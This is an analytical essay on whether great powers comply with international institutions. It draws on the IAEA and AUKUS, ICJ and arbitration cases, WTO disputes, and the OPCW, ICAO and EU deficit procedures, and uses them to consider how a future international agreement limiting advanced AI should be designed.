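In the dispute over AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, China has wanted the IAEA's members to do more. Under a plan announced in March 2023, the United States will deliver three nuclear-powered submarines to Australia in the early 2030s, with British and Australian-built ones to follow. They will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will use highly enriched uranium. Australia has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Such agreements let a state take material out of routine safeguards for a military use other than weapons, on terms it arranges with the IAEA. No state had done so when the three partners announced their project in 2021.

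China argues that the AUKUS plan seriously undermines the non-proliferation system and that all IAEA members should help decide how to handle it. China has repeatedly raised the plan at the Board, and in 2022 it drafted a critical resolution for the General Conference but withdrew it before a vote. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that in 2025 China hosted a workshop on AUKUS and obtained another session at the General Conference, where Pakistan and Russia also called for a wider discussion. Australia called the agenda item "politically motivated and unnecessary". Britain, speaking for the three partners, had told the Board that the item "falsely implies an active compliance problem where none exists".

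Britain was right on the specific question of noncompliance. Australia had received no submarines or fuel, so there was no breach to find, and China was asking for a debate between governments, not a finding. Any later safeguards case would also be mainly against Australia, because the two nuclear-weapon states in the partnership have only voluntary-offer safeguards agreements.

China's worry about precedent is more reasonable. Egypt, which has no obvious side in this dispute, also told the General Conference that the arrangement would set a precedent. A month later, President Trump said he had approved a South Korean plan to build a nuclear-powered submarine, and Brazil is already working on its own.

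Neither side has been consistent about what the IAEA may discuss. China thought the Board exceeded its mandate on Ukraine, but on AUKUS it wants all members involved in arrangements that the secretariat normally negotiates in confidence. Australia and Britain supported the Board's resolutions on Ukraine but regard the AUKUS item as a distraction.

### Should an AI agreement exempt the strongest states?

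An agreement limiting advanced AI could apply the same rules to every country, making the United States and China the main countries under inspection. Under the NPT, the strongest members have never had to follow the same rules as the rest. The drafters could instead copy the NPT by exempting the two leading countries and focusing on keeping the others from catching up.

Rules that applied equally to every country would send inspectors to the companies building the most advanced AI. Belfield estimates that governance of such AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and most of the likely candidates are American or Chinese. The countries that negotiated the NPT could defend exempting the nuclear powers because they most wanted to prevent more countries from getting the bomb. But if the worry about AI is that a developer might lose control of its own system, an agreement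 that exempted the leading developers would leave out most of the risk.

Equal rules would also benefit the two AI powers, because each could learn what the other was doing. The nuclear superpowers had to arrange that separately, in treaties with each other. Other countries might also find equal rules easier to accept. In 2025, 55 years after the NPT came into force, non-aligned states were still demanding that the nuclear powers accept comprehensive safeguards.

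Washington and Beijing might never sign an AI agreement, but the voluntary offer agreements suggest that great powers will accept a strong procedure if they can choose what it covers. They would probably want to exclude sites that matter to national security, as the United States did in its nuclear agreement. This exclusion would weaken an AI agreement more than it weakened the nuclear one, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers and the military, so a government could plausibly claim it for almost any large data centre.

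People who favour exempting the leaders can reply that an unequal agreement is better than none. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and the NPT's supporters give it some of the credit. An AI version could likewise limit the number of countries able to build the most dangerous systems, leaving the two leaders to deal with each other.

An international AI body could also use the supply of chips to enforce its rules. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how it regulates AI. A registry would give each chip a unique identity, and auditors would check at random that chips were where they should be. He does not propose exempting the United States, but the threat of losing access to chips would work mainly on countries that depend on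 imports. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips, and only somewhat more on China, which also makes its own.

An exemption needs a cut-off, and governments just short of it will resent it. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the NPT's cut-off, has never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. A cut-off based on computing power could encourage countries to add capacity quickly to qualify. If the exempt powers promise future restraint in exchange, the other members should insist on a deadline, a measurable limit and a body that can rule on compliance, all of which the Marshall Islands lacked when it sued nuclear powers over disarmament in 2014.

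Voluntary offers might still work as a trial. The United States and China could each list some data centres, and companies could find out whether inspectors can do their job without exposing trade secrets. But a clean report on the listed sites would not show that either country was keeping to a limit, because a forbidden training run could happen elsewhere. For an agreement meant to restrain the most capable AI, equal rules are better, even if they take longer to negotiate.

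## What happened when courts and tribunals ruled against great powers?

The Marshall Islands lost on a preliminary point, so the case did not show whether Britain would have obeyed a ruling on disarmament. Other countries have taken great powers to court and won. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016) that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or national security. He published the essay the day before a tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea. That case and an older one against the United States support his claim, a Russian case supports it only in part, and the record of the World Trade Organization (WTO) is much harder to reconcile with it.

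### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ in April 1984. It relied on declarations in which each country had agreed in advance to let the court hear disputes between them, an arrangement called compulsory jurisdiction.

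The United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the American declaration "shall not apply to disputes with any Central American State", effective immediately. In November 1984 the ICJ held that the United States was bound by the notice period and that a 1956 friendship treaty with Nicaragua also gave the court jurisdiction. The United States had a respectable argument against jurisdiction under the declarations, because Nicaragua had never completed the formalities of its 1929 acceptance. Five of the sixteen judges rejected jurisdiction based on the declarations.

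The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, and that October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court continued without it. On June 27, 1986, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, it ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting the contras, attacking Nicaraguan territory and laying the mines, and that it owed compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to give the contras $100 million.

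Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and in October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply. The United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to three, but the Assembly could not compel the United States to comply.

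The court never set the amount of compensation. The Sandinistas lost an election in 1990, and the new government, which wanted good relations with Washington, dropped the case in 1991. The United States has never paid compensation under the judgment or renewed its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, though other states can still sue it under particular treaties. Congress stopped military aid to the contras in 1988, but a regional peace plan and the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran explain that better than the judgment does.

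### The South China Sea award

The Philippines brought its case against China in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. Members of the convention accept that some disputes can go to arbitration even if the other side stays away. China stayed away, saying that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded by a declaration in 2006. The five arbitrators replied that they would decide only what rights at sea a given rock or reef could create and whether China had behaved lawfully, and would not rule on sovereignty or boundaries.

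On July 12, 2016, an arbitral tribunal ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea on Chinese maps. The tribunal also ruled that China had acted unlawfully by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef, inside the Philippines' economic zone, and by keeping Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal.

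Fortune (2016) reported that China's foreign ministry immediately published a detailed rebuttal and declared the award void. Chinese diplomats had begun campaigning for support from friendly countries such as Russia and Cambodia before the award came out. China-US Focus took this campaign as a sign that the ruling mattered to Beijing, because a country that wants others to welcome its rise needs to appear to follow the rules.

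The 2016 South China Sea award did not make China give anything up permanently. Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines two weeks before the award, chose not to press it because he hoped for Chinese investment. In late 2016 China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, as the arbitrators had required, but treated this as a favour to a friendly president. Its coast guard has since driven Philippine boats off with water cannon, and in 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal. China still occupies the artificial islands and has never accepted the award. The award did give the Philippines a legal position that other governments have adopted, including the United States since 2020.

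### The Arctic Sunrise

In September 2013 Russian agents seized the Arctic Sunrise, a Greenpeace ship sailing under the Dutch flag, in international waters after a protest at an oil platform. They arrested all 30 people on board. The Netherlands took Russia to arbitration under the same convention the Philippines had used. Russia refused to take part, arguing that it had excluded disputes over law enforcement when it joined.

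Russia also rejected an interim order from the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg to release the ship and crew on payment of a bond, but it then released both on its own terms. The Russian parliament passed an amnesty that freed the crew in December 2013, shortly before Russia hosted the Winter Olympics, and the ship left after 11 months, according to DutchNews.nl. In 2015 the arbitrators ruled that Russia had breached the convention, and in July 2017 they ordered it to pay €5.4 million in damages, as ASIL reported. Russia had already said it would not recognise the ruling.

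In May 2019, Russia and the Netherlands announced what the Dutch foreign ministry called "a full and final settlement", with confidential terms, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to award 3mln to Greenpeace in settlement* (2019). Press reports put the payment at €2.7 million or more, which Raam op Rusland's *Russian-Dutch settlement on Arctic Sunrise is a recognition of international law* noted was about half the damages. The joint statement left each side's legal position intact, so Russia did not concede that the arbitrators were right or even had jurisdiction, according to UiT's *Settlement of the dispute concerning the Arctic Sunrise* (2019). A Greenpeace lawyer nonetheless welcomed Russia's agreement to a declaration that he said confirmed the substance of the ruling.

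Russia probably would not have paid anything without the award, which gave both sides a rough value for the claim. But the case was easy to settle because Russia had released the ship years before, the sum was trivial for a state, and paying it did not require Russia to change anything it was still doing.

### How a WTO ruling takes effect

Governments that join the WTO, founded in 1995, accept its jurisdiction over all disputes under its trade agreements, so they cannot refuse to be sued. The United States and China have both regularly appeared to defend themselves.

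Under the GATT, the earlier trade system, members adopted rulings by consensus, so the losing country could block a ruling against it. The United States disliked this and began punishing countries it judged to be breaking the rules. In *Supplying Compliance*, Brewster and Chilton describe the WTO procedure as a compromise. The United States got binding rulings on a timetable, while Europe and Japan got a promise that no member would retaliate before the WTO had ruled.

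A WTO complaint starts with 60 days of talks. If these fail, a panel of trade experts hears the case. Until 2019, either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. The report goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes every member. Members adopt the report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. An AI agreement could copy this rule, called reverse consensus, which makes adoption almost automatic because the winner would have to reject a ruling in its own favor to block it.

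The loser then gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its law or policy. If it doesn't, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports, and members grant this by reverse consensus too. The retaliation can only match the harm the breach is causing, and arbitrators decide the amount if the two sides disagree. The winner gets nothing for past losses, so a government that delays keeps what it gained in the meantime. Reich (2017), in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*, looked at 36 panel reports on whether a losing state had complied, and found full compliance in only three. He doubts that many of the rest were honest disagreements about what the ruling required.

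Retaliation, or the threat of it, has led the United States to comply with trade rulings. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The United States lost its appeal at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in November 2003, and the European Union was ready to raise tariffs on $2.2 billion worth of American goods. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within a month. In 2004, after the EU had begun to retaliate in another case, Congress repealed a tax break for exporters that WTO judges had found to be an illegal subsidy.

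Other disputes were less fully resolved. When Brazil won a case over American cotton subsidies and gained the right to retaliate, the United States paid Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year from 2010 and then $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute. Antigua, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling. It claimed $3.4 billion a year in lost trade and arbitrators awarded $21 million, but the United States kept the restrictions.

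### How often the United States and China complied

Estimates of WTO compliance vary widely because researchers count different things. Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022), in *Legalization and Compliance*, checked whether the losing state had changed its policy by the deadline, which fell on average 11 months after the ruling. Reich counted a state as complying if the winner never asked to retaliate against it. Brewster and Chilton studied only the United States, and checked in which of its 37 losses it had fully complied by early 2012. Davey, in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, cites a review of how losing states carried out rulings in the WTO's first ten years.

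| Study | Measure | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davey | Carried out the ruling, first ten years | 83% | Not given |
| Reich | No request to retaliate, 1995–2015 | About 80% | About 65% |
| Brewster and Chilton | Full compliance by early 2012 | Not studied | 65% (24 of 37) |
| Kucik and colleagues | Policy changed by the deadline, 1995–2015 | 48% | About 48% |

On these figures, the United States eventually complied with roughly two rulings in three. It complied on time about as often as other members and more often than the European Union, which met only 25% of its deadlines. But it accounted for most of the cases in which a member resisted complying. Of the 38 requests to retaliate that members filed between 1995 and 2015, 26 were against the United States.

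No member asked to retaliate against China in those years. By October 2021, other members had brought complaints against it over 34 separate matters, of which 27 had been closed, 15 by settlement and 12 after a ruling. China usually repealed or rewrote the disputed measure. In 2014 it lost a case brought by the United States, the EU and Japan over its export quotas and duties on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. It dropped both the quotas and the duties, although it considered control over these metals strategically important. Its main refusal was over film imports, which it kept under state control, though it agreed to admit more American films.

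Much of this compliance was narrow. China kept its duties on a type of American electrical steel for five years, even though it lost the case about halfway through. A year after China ended the rare earth quotas, the United States and the EU brought new cases over similar restrictions on other raw materials. In 2025 China restricted rare earth exports again, through a licensing system it justified on security grounds. China has also often complied when the ruling suited reforms it already wanted.

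### The end of the Appellate Body

WTO members choose Appellate Body judges by ordinary consensus, not reverse consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017, according to St. James in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. An appeal needs three judges, and from December 11, 2019, the Appellate Body had too few to hear one.

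American officials complained that the judges had invented obligations that governments never accepted. They objected most to rulings against a practice called zeroing. When American officials worked out whether a foreign company was selling below a fair price, they ignored its sales above that price, which led to higher duties. In a case Mexico brought over stainless steel, the Appellate Body relied on its own earlier decisions to rule against zeroing, although under WTO rules those decisions bind only the parties to each dispute. The United States missed its 2009 deadline to comply and reached only a partial settlement, in 2013.

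Kucik and colleagues found some support for the American complaint. In about two-thirds of the appeal reports that relied on precedent, the judges had extended an earlier ruling to a new area of law. In their model, the chance that a state would comply on time was 51% where the judges had made no such extensions and 23% where they had made about seven. The 23% estimate is rough, and the correlation cannot prove that the extensions caused late or failed compliance, but it suggests that a body with power over strong states should be cautious about expanding the treaty's meaning through its rulings.

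The United States lost 89% of the WTO disputes brought against it, compared with an average of 92% for all members, according to Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*. This weakens the complaint that the WTO was biased against the United States. Governments mostly sue when they expect to win, so a high loss rate alone doesn't show bias.

A government that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Members cannot adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending, so "appealing into the void," as diplomats call it, stops the case.

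The United States blocked the most important recent rulings against it this way. In 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a case. In December 2022 the panels ruled that the tariffs broke WTO rules and did not qualify for the security exception, which covers war or another "emergency in international relations". The Biden administration replied that the WTO had no authority to review a country's judgement of its own security and that it would not remove the tariffs because of the rulings. The next month it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case. Trump doubled the steel tariff to 50% in 2025.

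In February 2026 the United States again appealed into the void, challenging a ruling on clean energy tax credits on the same day that it blocked a proposal to appoint judges to the Appellate Body (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). China says it wants the Appellate Body restored, but it has also filed such appeals, most notably in 2023 after losing a case over its retaliation for the American steel tariffs.

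On November 24, 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 WTO members, put forward the proposal to appoint judges for the 102nd time, and the United States rejected it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Members promised in 2022 to fix the system by the end of 2024 but missed that deadline. A ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 made no meaningful progress on reform, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). China, the EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

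Governments still bring cases. At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States objected, but a defendant can do that only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. If Brazil wins, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

### Do great powers obey courts?

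Allison's essay was partly a reply to American officials who were urging China to respect the coming award. He pointed out that the United States had ignored the Nicaragua judgment and Russia the Dutch case, so China would only be doing what other great powers did by ignoring the award. Julian Ku, an American law professor, had similarly predicted in Opinio Juris' *Why China Will Ignore the UNCLOS Tribunal Judgment* (2015) that China would ignore the ruling and probably get away with it.

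Others objected that this treated a great power's initial defiance as final. Rappler complained that Allison had left out great powers that rejected both the arbitration and the verdict but later complied. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* argued that he made China's defiance look normal, even though history shows that small countries can eventually prevail. Jill Goldenziel, commenting on Ku's post, thought that international law mattered more than it had in the 1980s and that China could not disregard it while trying to improve its trade relations.

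Inquirer's *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?* covers all nuclear-armed states that have lost cases to weaker states. This includes India, which accepted a 2014 award that gave Bangladesh about three-quarters of a disputed area in the Bay of Bengal. But India had taken part in the case, and both countries wanted a settled boundary so they could explore for gas.

The Arctic Sunrise payment, made three years after Allison wrote, weakens one of his examples, but China's conduct in the South China Sea over the past decade has supported him. His general claim is hard to disprove because he limits it to rulings that a government sees as a threat to its sovereignty or security. If a great power complies, Allison can say that it never saw a threat. This narrow claim is probably right, but it has little bearing on the many other rulings. It would be wrong to conclude from it that great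 powers ignore international courts, since the United States and China have changed dozens of trade measures after losing cases.

### Why some rulings changed conduct

The two American steel cases come close to a natural experiment. After WTO rulings against the tariffs, Bush dropped his in 2003, but Biden kept Trump's in 2022. Unlike Bush, Biden could keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a WTO Appellate Body that had stopped functioning. Trump had also justified his tariffs on national security grounds. Retaliation alone doesn't explain the difference, because several trading partners retaliated against Trump's tariffs in 2018 without waiting for a WTO ruling, and the United States still kept most of those tariffs.

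Security and territorial stakes seem to discourage compliance more than financial ones do. Kucik and colleagues note that WTO members comply more often when more trade is at stake. Russia could comply by paying for a past seizure, but China would have had to give up control of reefs where it had built military bases.

Prior consent explains less of the difference between these cases than one might expect. The United States, China and Russia had all agreed in advance to some form of binding judgment, and each then said that its consent didn't cover the case against it. Clearer drafting would remove that excuse, but a state could still reject the ruling, as the United States did over the steel tariffs, where the WTO's jurisdiction was about as clear as jurisdiction gets in international law.

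Reciprocity probably did more to encourage compliance. The United States and China both bring WTO cases as well as defend them, so each has a reason to want rulings obeyed. The United States had no comparable use for the ICJ in the 1980s, and China had no plans to sue its neighbours over the law of the sea.

The evidence is mixed on whether a winner's power to retaliate makes compliance more likely. Antigua's experience and the EU's success over steel suggest that it does. Yet Brewster and Chilton found that the United States was no more likely to comply when the winner bought more American exports and so could do more harm by retaliating. The best predictor was whether Congress had to change a law. When it did, the probability of noncompliance was 42 to 63 percentage points higher. The study covers only 37 cases, but the result makes sense, since a president can withdraw a tariff alone,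 while changing a law requires a majority in Congress.

A limit on training runs would look more like a security matter than a trade one, and the losing government would almost certainly describe it that way. That makes defiance more likely. But the United States and China would each rely on the other to keep to the same limit, a stronger form of reciprocity than either had in the cases it defied. Drafters could make compliance more likely by ensuring the American president already has the legal power to halt a forbidden run, so that correcting a breach would not need a vote in Congress.

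## Have political bodies found their most powerful members in breach?

An AI agreement is more likely to leave its decisions to a board of governments, as the IAEA does, than to judges. Outside the nuclear field, such boards have dealt with accusations against the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany, on subjects from nerve gas to budget deficits. They have sometimes ruled against these countries, but more often they used milder language or voted to do nothing.

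### The missed chemical weapons deadlines

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. Members could ask for an extension to April 29, 2012, at the latest. The United States and Russia both received the full extension, and both admitted well before the new deadline that they would miss it. According to the OPCW, the United States had destroyed 90% of its most dangerous category of weapons by the end of 2011, and Russia had destroyed 60%.

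Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all the members can suspend a noncompliant state's rights, recommend collective measures against it, and bring grave cases to the UN. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council did not consider Article XII a viable option for missed destruction deadlines, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), and it never made the formal request to correct the problem that is required before a suspension.

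The members instead wrote a decision for the occasion, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). It does not contain the words "violation" or "non-compliance", and it notes that any failure to meet the deadline would be for reasons "unrelated to the commitment of these States Parties" to the treaty. States with weapons left after the deadline had to finish destroying them "in the shortest time possible", submit a detailed plan with a completion date, report on progress at every regular session of the Executive Council, and invite its delegates to visit. These states chose their own completion dates, which the Council would only consider and note.

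The Executive Council backed this text by 39 votes to one, with one member absent. OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011) records that the United States, Russia and Libya, the three countries the text was about, voted for it. The full conference adopted the text by 101 votes to one on December 1, 2011.

Iran cast the only no vote both times. It wanted the members to recognise the situation as noncompliance, report it to the UN and set a short time limit. Its ambassador called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance", and his American counterpart dismissed the speech as a "political rant", according to Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC’s 2012 Deadline*. Sergey Batsanov, who had negotiated the convention for Moscow, thought Iran's vote had more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme. He was probably right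 about the motive, but Iran had the better legal argument because the treaty ruled out any later deadline. A 2013 article by David Koplow, an American law professor, has the words "The U.S. Violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention" in its title.

OPCW (2017) announced that Russia had finished destroying its 39,967 declared tonnes of chemical weapons on September 27, 2017. OPCW (2023) announced that the United States had finished on July 7, 2023, more than eleven years late but slightly before the September 2023 date the U.S. Department of Defense had committed to. Both announcements cover only declared stocks. In March 2018, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury.

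Weaker members got the same treatment as the two strongest, so the 2011 decision was probably not a favour to the powerful. It also covered Libya, whose disposal plant had broken down shortly before its civil war. Albania had missed its deadline in 2007, reportedly because its incinerator burned out, and had not asked for an extension. It finished a few months later and also escaped a finding. The members seem to have been lenient towards any government that admitted it was late, kept working and let inspectors watch. They would have learned nothing new from a formal finding. It is unclear whether they would have been as patient with Iran.

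### Russia and Flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. An international team of investigators concluded in 2018 that the launcher belonged to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Russia denies responsibility.

Australia and the Netherlands took the matter to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, in March 2022. Its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, lets the agency's 36-member Council decide disputes between members about what the treaty requires. Parties to a dispute cannot vote on it. A decision needs a majority of all the Council's members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Governments have seldom used the procedure. Alshamsi and Sipos, in *The Legal Concerns of the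 Settlement Disputes by the Council*, take this as a sign that governments do not welcome it.

In March 2023 the Council voted to hear the case (Reuters, *U.N. aviation council votes to hear MH17 case against Russia*, 2023). Russia took part in the early stages but withdrew in June 2024 (Bernama). On May 12, 2025, the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations under international air law (ICAO, 2025). The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) described the majority as large, and under the treaty's rule it must have included at least 19 states. The Council found that shooting down the aircraft did not conform with Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the first time in its roughly eight decades that the Council had decided the substance of a dispute.

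Australia's foreign minister said the Council also ordered Russia to negotiate full reparations (*Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*, Australian Aviation). Russia appealed to the ICJ on September 18, 2025, the first time it had started a case there.

Russia argues that Article 3 bis does not apply in armed conflict, and that Article 89 of the convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war, removed the whole matter from the Council's authority. The Council had answered that military operations are compatible with Article 3 bis if they respect the UN Charter or the laws of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further, arguing that a state cannot use a war it started to escape its treaty duties. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia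 was already the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

Russia also challenges the evidence in its appeal. The Council relied on reports from the criminal investigation and the Dutch Safety Board, and the Netherlands, one of the two accusers, had a part in both. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the judges to re-examine both the law and the facts, but to defer somewhat to the Council on how it weighed the evidence. Russia's objection is fair in principle, but it would be stronger if Russia had stayed to contest the reports before the Council.

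In November 2026 Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that the case had reached the merits stage and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). She called the Council politically biased and under Western control. She was right about the freeze, because the Chicago Convention suspends most Council decisions until an appeal is over. So Russia need not negotiate for now, and the families have received nothing from Russia under the decision.

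Russia had little support at ICAO by then. It lost its Council seat in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and failed to regain it in 2025. In November 2026 it did not stand, which Ukraine's foreign ministry called a success for the policy of isolating Moscow, according to УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). The Council also challenged Russia over more than MH17. In June 2025 it considered interference with satellite navigation around the Baltic and gave Russia thirty days to report what it had done to comply with its obligations (ICAO, 2025).

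Two earlier disasters suggest that findings depend partly on who is accused. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, the ICAO Council condemned the use of armed force. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290. The Council deplored the "tragic incident" and attributed it to errors in identifying the aircraft, but did not condemn the United States. The facts differed, since ICAO's investigators accepted that the American crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, but Iran thought the Council had been too lenient and took the case to the ICJ.

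### China, the United States and the Human Rights Council

The UN Human Rights Council has 47 member states, elected by the General Assembly. It decides by a simple majority of members voting yes or no, and a member can vote on a text about itself. Its resolutions express a political judgement and cannot bind the state they concern.

At the end of August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several other Western countries then asked the Human Rights Council only to debate the report, not to condemn China or open an inquiry. The Council rejected the proposal on October 6, by 19 votes to 17 with 11 abstentions. China voted no, as did Muslim-majority countries including Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Several countries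 that voted no said that the motion was political or that the Council should rely on dialogue.

The next day the Council voted on whether to appoint an independent expert to monitor human rights inside Russia. This motion also got 17 votes, but it passed because only six states voted against it and 24 abstained. Thirteen of the 19 governments that had voted against a debate on China abstained on Russia. Russia could not vote because it had left the Council in April, when the General Assembly suspended it over the invasion of Ukraine.

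These two votes come closer to a controlled comparison than anything else in the record. The same body held both in the same week, the accusing group was the same size each time, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council. China did better because more governments were willing to vote no on its behalf. Trade and investment may explain much of that, though some governments object to resolutions about any single country, and others may have seen Russia's invasion as more serious. China's margin was thin, and the debate would have gone ahead if three of the eleven abstaining states had voted yes.

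The Council also softened a text on the United States in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. African states requested an urgent debate and circulated a draft that would have set up an international commission of inquiry into racism and police violence in the United States and elsewhere. After American allies objected, the Council dropped the commission and instead asked the UN human rights chief for a report on police violence against people of African descent worldwide, including Floyd's death. The Council adopted that version without a vote.

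The United States had left the Human Rights Council in 2018, so it could neither vote nor speak as a member, but its allies on the Council were able to get the text weakened. The weaker text still resulted in a report in 2021, which led the Council to create a panel of experts on racism in policing. The panel visited several American cities in 2023. The Xinjiang vote left the Council with nothing to follow up, and China received no comparable visit.

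### France, Germany and the 3% limit

Under the European Union's treaties, a member's budget deficit should normally stay below 3% of its national income. The European Commission monitors the figures, but finance ministers, meeting in the EU's Council, decide whether a country has an "excessive deficit" and what it must do. If a country using the euro ignores their recommendations, the ministers can declare that it has taken no effective action, give it formal notice to cut its deficit and finally fine it.

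In 2003 the ministers found that Germany had an excessive deficit, and a few months later they found that France did too. They told both countries to correct their deficits by 2004. Neither was on course to do so, and in the autumn the Commission recommended moving both towards formal notice, the last stage before fines.

On November 25, 2003, the Commission's proposals against France and Germany failed to win enough votes from the ministers. Each step required two-thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the country concerned, but France could vote on Germany's case and Germany on France's. At the formal notice stage only euro countries voted. In the case against France, the other eleven held 60 votes, of which 40 were needed. Germany and Italy had ten each, so they and any one other country could block the measure. Over the objections of Spain, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland,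 the ministers adopted conclusions that put the procedure on hold and recorded French and German promises to reduce their deficits by 2005.

The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Council* that the ministers could not invent an alternative to the steps in the treaty. It annulled the part of their conclusions that had suspended the procedure and rewritten the earlier recommendations, but refused to treat the failed vote as a decision it could annul. The court therefore could not make the ministers vote to act, although they had to follow the procedure if they did.

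The victory changed little for France and Germany. The EU loosened the deficit rules in 2005, and both countries left the procedure in 2007 without paying a fine, after bringing their deficits down. Smaller members noticed, including Portugal, which had been the first euro country to enter the procedure, in 2002, and had made unpopular cuts to satisfy it.

In 2011, after the debt crisis in Greece and other euro countries, the EU changed the voting rule so that a fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. To avoid a fine, a government now needs that majority on its side, whereas in 2003 France and Germany needed only enough allies to stop a penalty from passing.

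Even so, in 2016 the Commission recommended reducing the fines on Spain and Portugal to zero, and the ministers agreed. That year the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it had given France leeway on its deficit "because it is France". The new rule had made it harder for ministers to protect a large country, so more depended on whether the Commission was willing to accuse one.

### Do boards act only against isolated states?

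The decisions vary in what the governments were asked to do, and only some of them concerned a legal breach.

| Body and accused | Date | Vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW: United States, Russia and Libya | December 2011 | 101–1 | Set up reporting and visits without declaring a breach |
| ICAO Council: Russia | May 2025 | "Large majority" | Found a breach |
| Human Rights Council: United States | June 2020 | No vote | Replaced a proposed inquiry with a worldwide report |
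| Human Rights Council: China | October 6, 2022 | 17–19–11 | Refused a debate |
| Human Rights Council: Russia | October 7, 2022 | 17–6–24 | Appointed an expert to monitor Russia |
| EU finance ministers: France and Germany | November 2003 | Short of two-thirds | Put the procedure on hold |

At first sight, the table suggests that boards protect strong states that have supporters and act against those that don't. Russia is the best evidence that support matters more than strength. In 2011, governments that disagreed about much else helped it avoid a finding of breach. By 2022 it had the same nuclear arsenal and the same veto, but far fewer governments would vote for it. The IAEA Board's resolutions on the Ukrainian nuclear plants also fit this pattern.

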